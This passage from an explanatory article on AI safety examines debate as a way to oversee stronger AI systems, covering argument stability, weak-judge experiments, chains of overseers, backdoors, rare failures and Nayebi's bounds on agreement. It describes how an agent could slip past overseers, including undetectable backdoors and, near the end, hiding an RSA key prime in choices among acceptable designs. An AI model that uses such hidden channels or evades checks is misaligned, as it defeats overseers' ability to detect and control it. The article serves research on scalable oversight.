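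Bob can treat a correct argument the same way, which leaves an honest Alice only a small error to exploit on each part. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions are unlikely to change when each part is slightly doubtful. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For an argument with 12 parts, all of them necessary, ρ is 12.

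Evidence that overlaps is more stable. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, at least two of the 8 have to be wrong before the majority disappears. To claim with certainty that there is no majority, Bob has to give each of the 8 a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An honest Alice who knows that the studies are sound can easily exploit doubts that large. If an argument has three levels of subdivision, training needs on the order of ρ³ debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 for ρ = 4 and 1,728 for ρ = 12.

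Mathematical proofs are not very stable, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imprecise evidence. When an argument isn't stable enough, the protocol tends to reject it even if it's correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but overseers lose some good answers.

An honest Alice must also know the right answer to every question that her argument raises. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about 69 billion when q is 12. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody could run it on an open question. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular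 debate.

The version dated 23 July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes every existing debate protocol as insufficient in some way. One of its open problems is how to stop debaters from steering towards questions that people systematically get wrong, as Alice did with 91.

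### Experiments with weak judges

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment on handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. This figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, because it then won if the judge gave any wrong answer.

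In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

These debaters had information that the judge lacked. An overseer of a more capable AI system may have the same information and still not understand the work. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate helped on questions about hidden texts, but on the other tasks the results were mixed compared with a judge answering alone.

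Debate did beat "consultancy", in which one consultant argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* notes, the consultants in these comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed them would be right 50% of the time. If consultants were right 90% of the time, the same judge would be too, so the advantage of debate depends on how often consultants argue for the wrong answer.

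Results from newer models are still inconclusive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with model judges. All of them concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Both results are weak evidence, because about two in 40 experiments would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if debate had no effect. The human results are more encouraging for the original proposal, which had people as judges.

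*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure on average, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. If weak judges do find cooperation easier to follow, that would complicate oversight, because systems rewarded for agreeing could agree on a lie, as Irving and colleagues warn.

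In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a system tries to get past an overseer, and gave the players chess-style ratings. They also estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which would then check the next. The table shows their estimates for a total difference of 400 points in general ability. In chess, a player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of about 9%.

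| Game | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* cites this study and notes that oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best by far, but it still failed almost half the time, so it can't be the only protection against a serious harm.

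### Checking an answer and checking an agent

A debate about one answer checks only that answer. Developers hope that a system trained on many debates will also behave well when nobody checks it, but that is a further claim about every situation the system might meet. Irving and colleagues expected developers to run debates during training and then use only the opening answers. They also said that debate was not designed to solve the problem of unfamiliar situations. For a system that acts in the world, they proposed a separate debate about every action.

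A system could pass every debate in training and still contain a backdoor. AISI says such a backdoor may be impossible to detect before the input that triggers it appears.

Random tests can also miss an agent's rare failures, as they can in ordinary software. Suppose an agent causes serious harm in one in a million situations. If overseers check its behaviour perfectly in 10,000 random situations, they have a 99% chance of never seeing the failure. If the agent then meets 100 million situations a day, it will cause the harm about 100 times a day.

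### Nayebi's limits on agreement

Nayebi studies the more general question of how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree about their objectives. The model has N participants, M objectives and up to D possible states of the world for each task. Each objective scores every state between 0 and 1. Two participants agree if, with probability above 1 − δ, the scores they expect differ by at most ε.

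The assumptions are generous. The participants are rational, cooperate honestly, and at first have unlimited computation. Each knows what the others could learn in each possible state. But unlike in some earlier work, they can start with different beliefs, which is more realistic.

Under these conditions, Nayebi gives an explicit procedure. The participants keep telling each other what score they expect until their beliefs are compatible with a common starting point, and then use an agreement method of Scott Aaronson's. For one person, one AI system and one objective, the number of messages is at most of the order of

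D + 1/(ε²δ²).

When ε and δ are both 0.01, the second term is 100 million. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe the state, D is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, which is far larger than the second term. For participants with limited computation and noisy messages, Nayebi's bounds grow exponentially with D.

These are upper bounds, so this procedure might take this long, but other procedures might not. The same paper's lower bound for every possible procedure is of the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, which is only a handful for two participants and one objective. It becomes a serious obstacle when the number of objectives or participants is huge. The paper therefore supports agreeing on a few important objectives more than giving up on agreement. Its constructive results also show that D matters less when the participants start with the same beliefs. They then need only about 1/(δε²) messages, a million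 in this example, however many states there are.

A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds that when there are many states and limited samples, overseers will tend to miss rare states with high losses. Agreement on expected scores doesn't prevent this. A state with a probability of one in a million can change the expected score by at most one millionth, so two participants can agree within 0.01 even if one of them ignores a catastrophe that rare.

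Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the parts of a task that matter most for safety. Suppose overseers know that the one-in-a-million failure can occur only when the agent has access to a hospital's drug pumps, which it has in one situation in 1,000. In those situations, the failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, so 10,000 tests there would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. This calculation assumes that the overseers chose the right situations and the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

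### Which actions oversight can limit

Oversight reduces an agent's effective power only over actions whose effects someone can check before they matter. If a judge must approve every change to a program after a debate, the agent can make only the changes the judge approves. If the agent can publish a document directly, even a perfect debate an hour later can't undo its effect on people who have already read it. For a medical treatment whose harm appears after ten years, even a long delay may not give the judge anything to check.

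Overseers can use debate to check more actions if they make those actions slower or reversible, for example by letting a bank cancel the agent's payments for a day. But if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each debate needs five minutes of a person's attention, judging them all takes about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict the human verdicts, but those models would be imperfect checks like the ones in the previous section.

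AISI's agenda also discusses tasks with many acceptable solutions, where an agent could choose among them for a hidden purpose. If 1,024 designs would all pass the check, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of information. After 103 such tasks, the agent could have sent one of the primes of a 2,048-bit RSA key to anyone who knew how to read the designs, even though every design was good. Overseers could prevent much of this by choosing at random among acceptable designs, provided that the agent hadn't written all the candidates itself.
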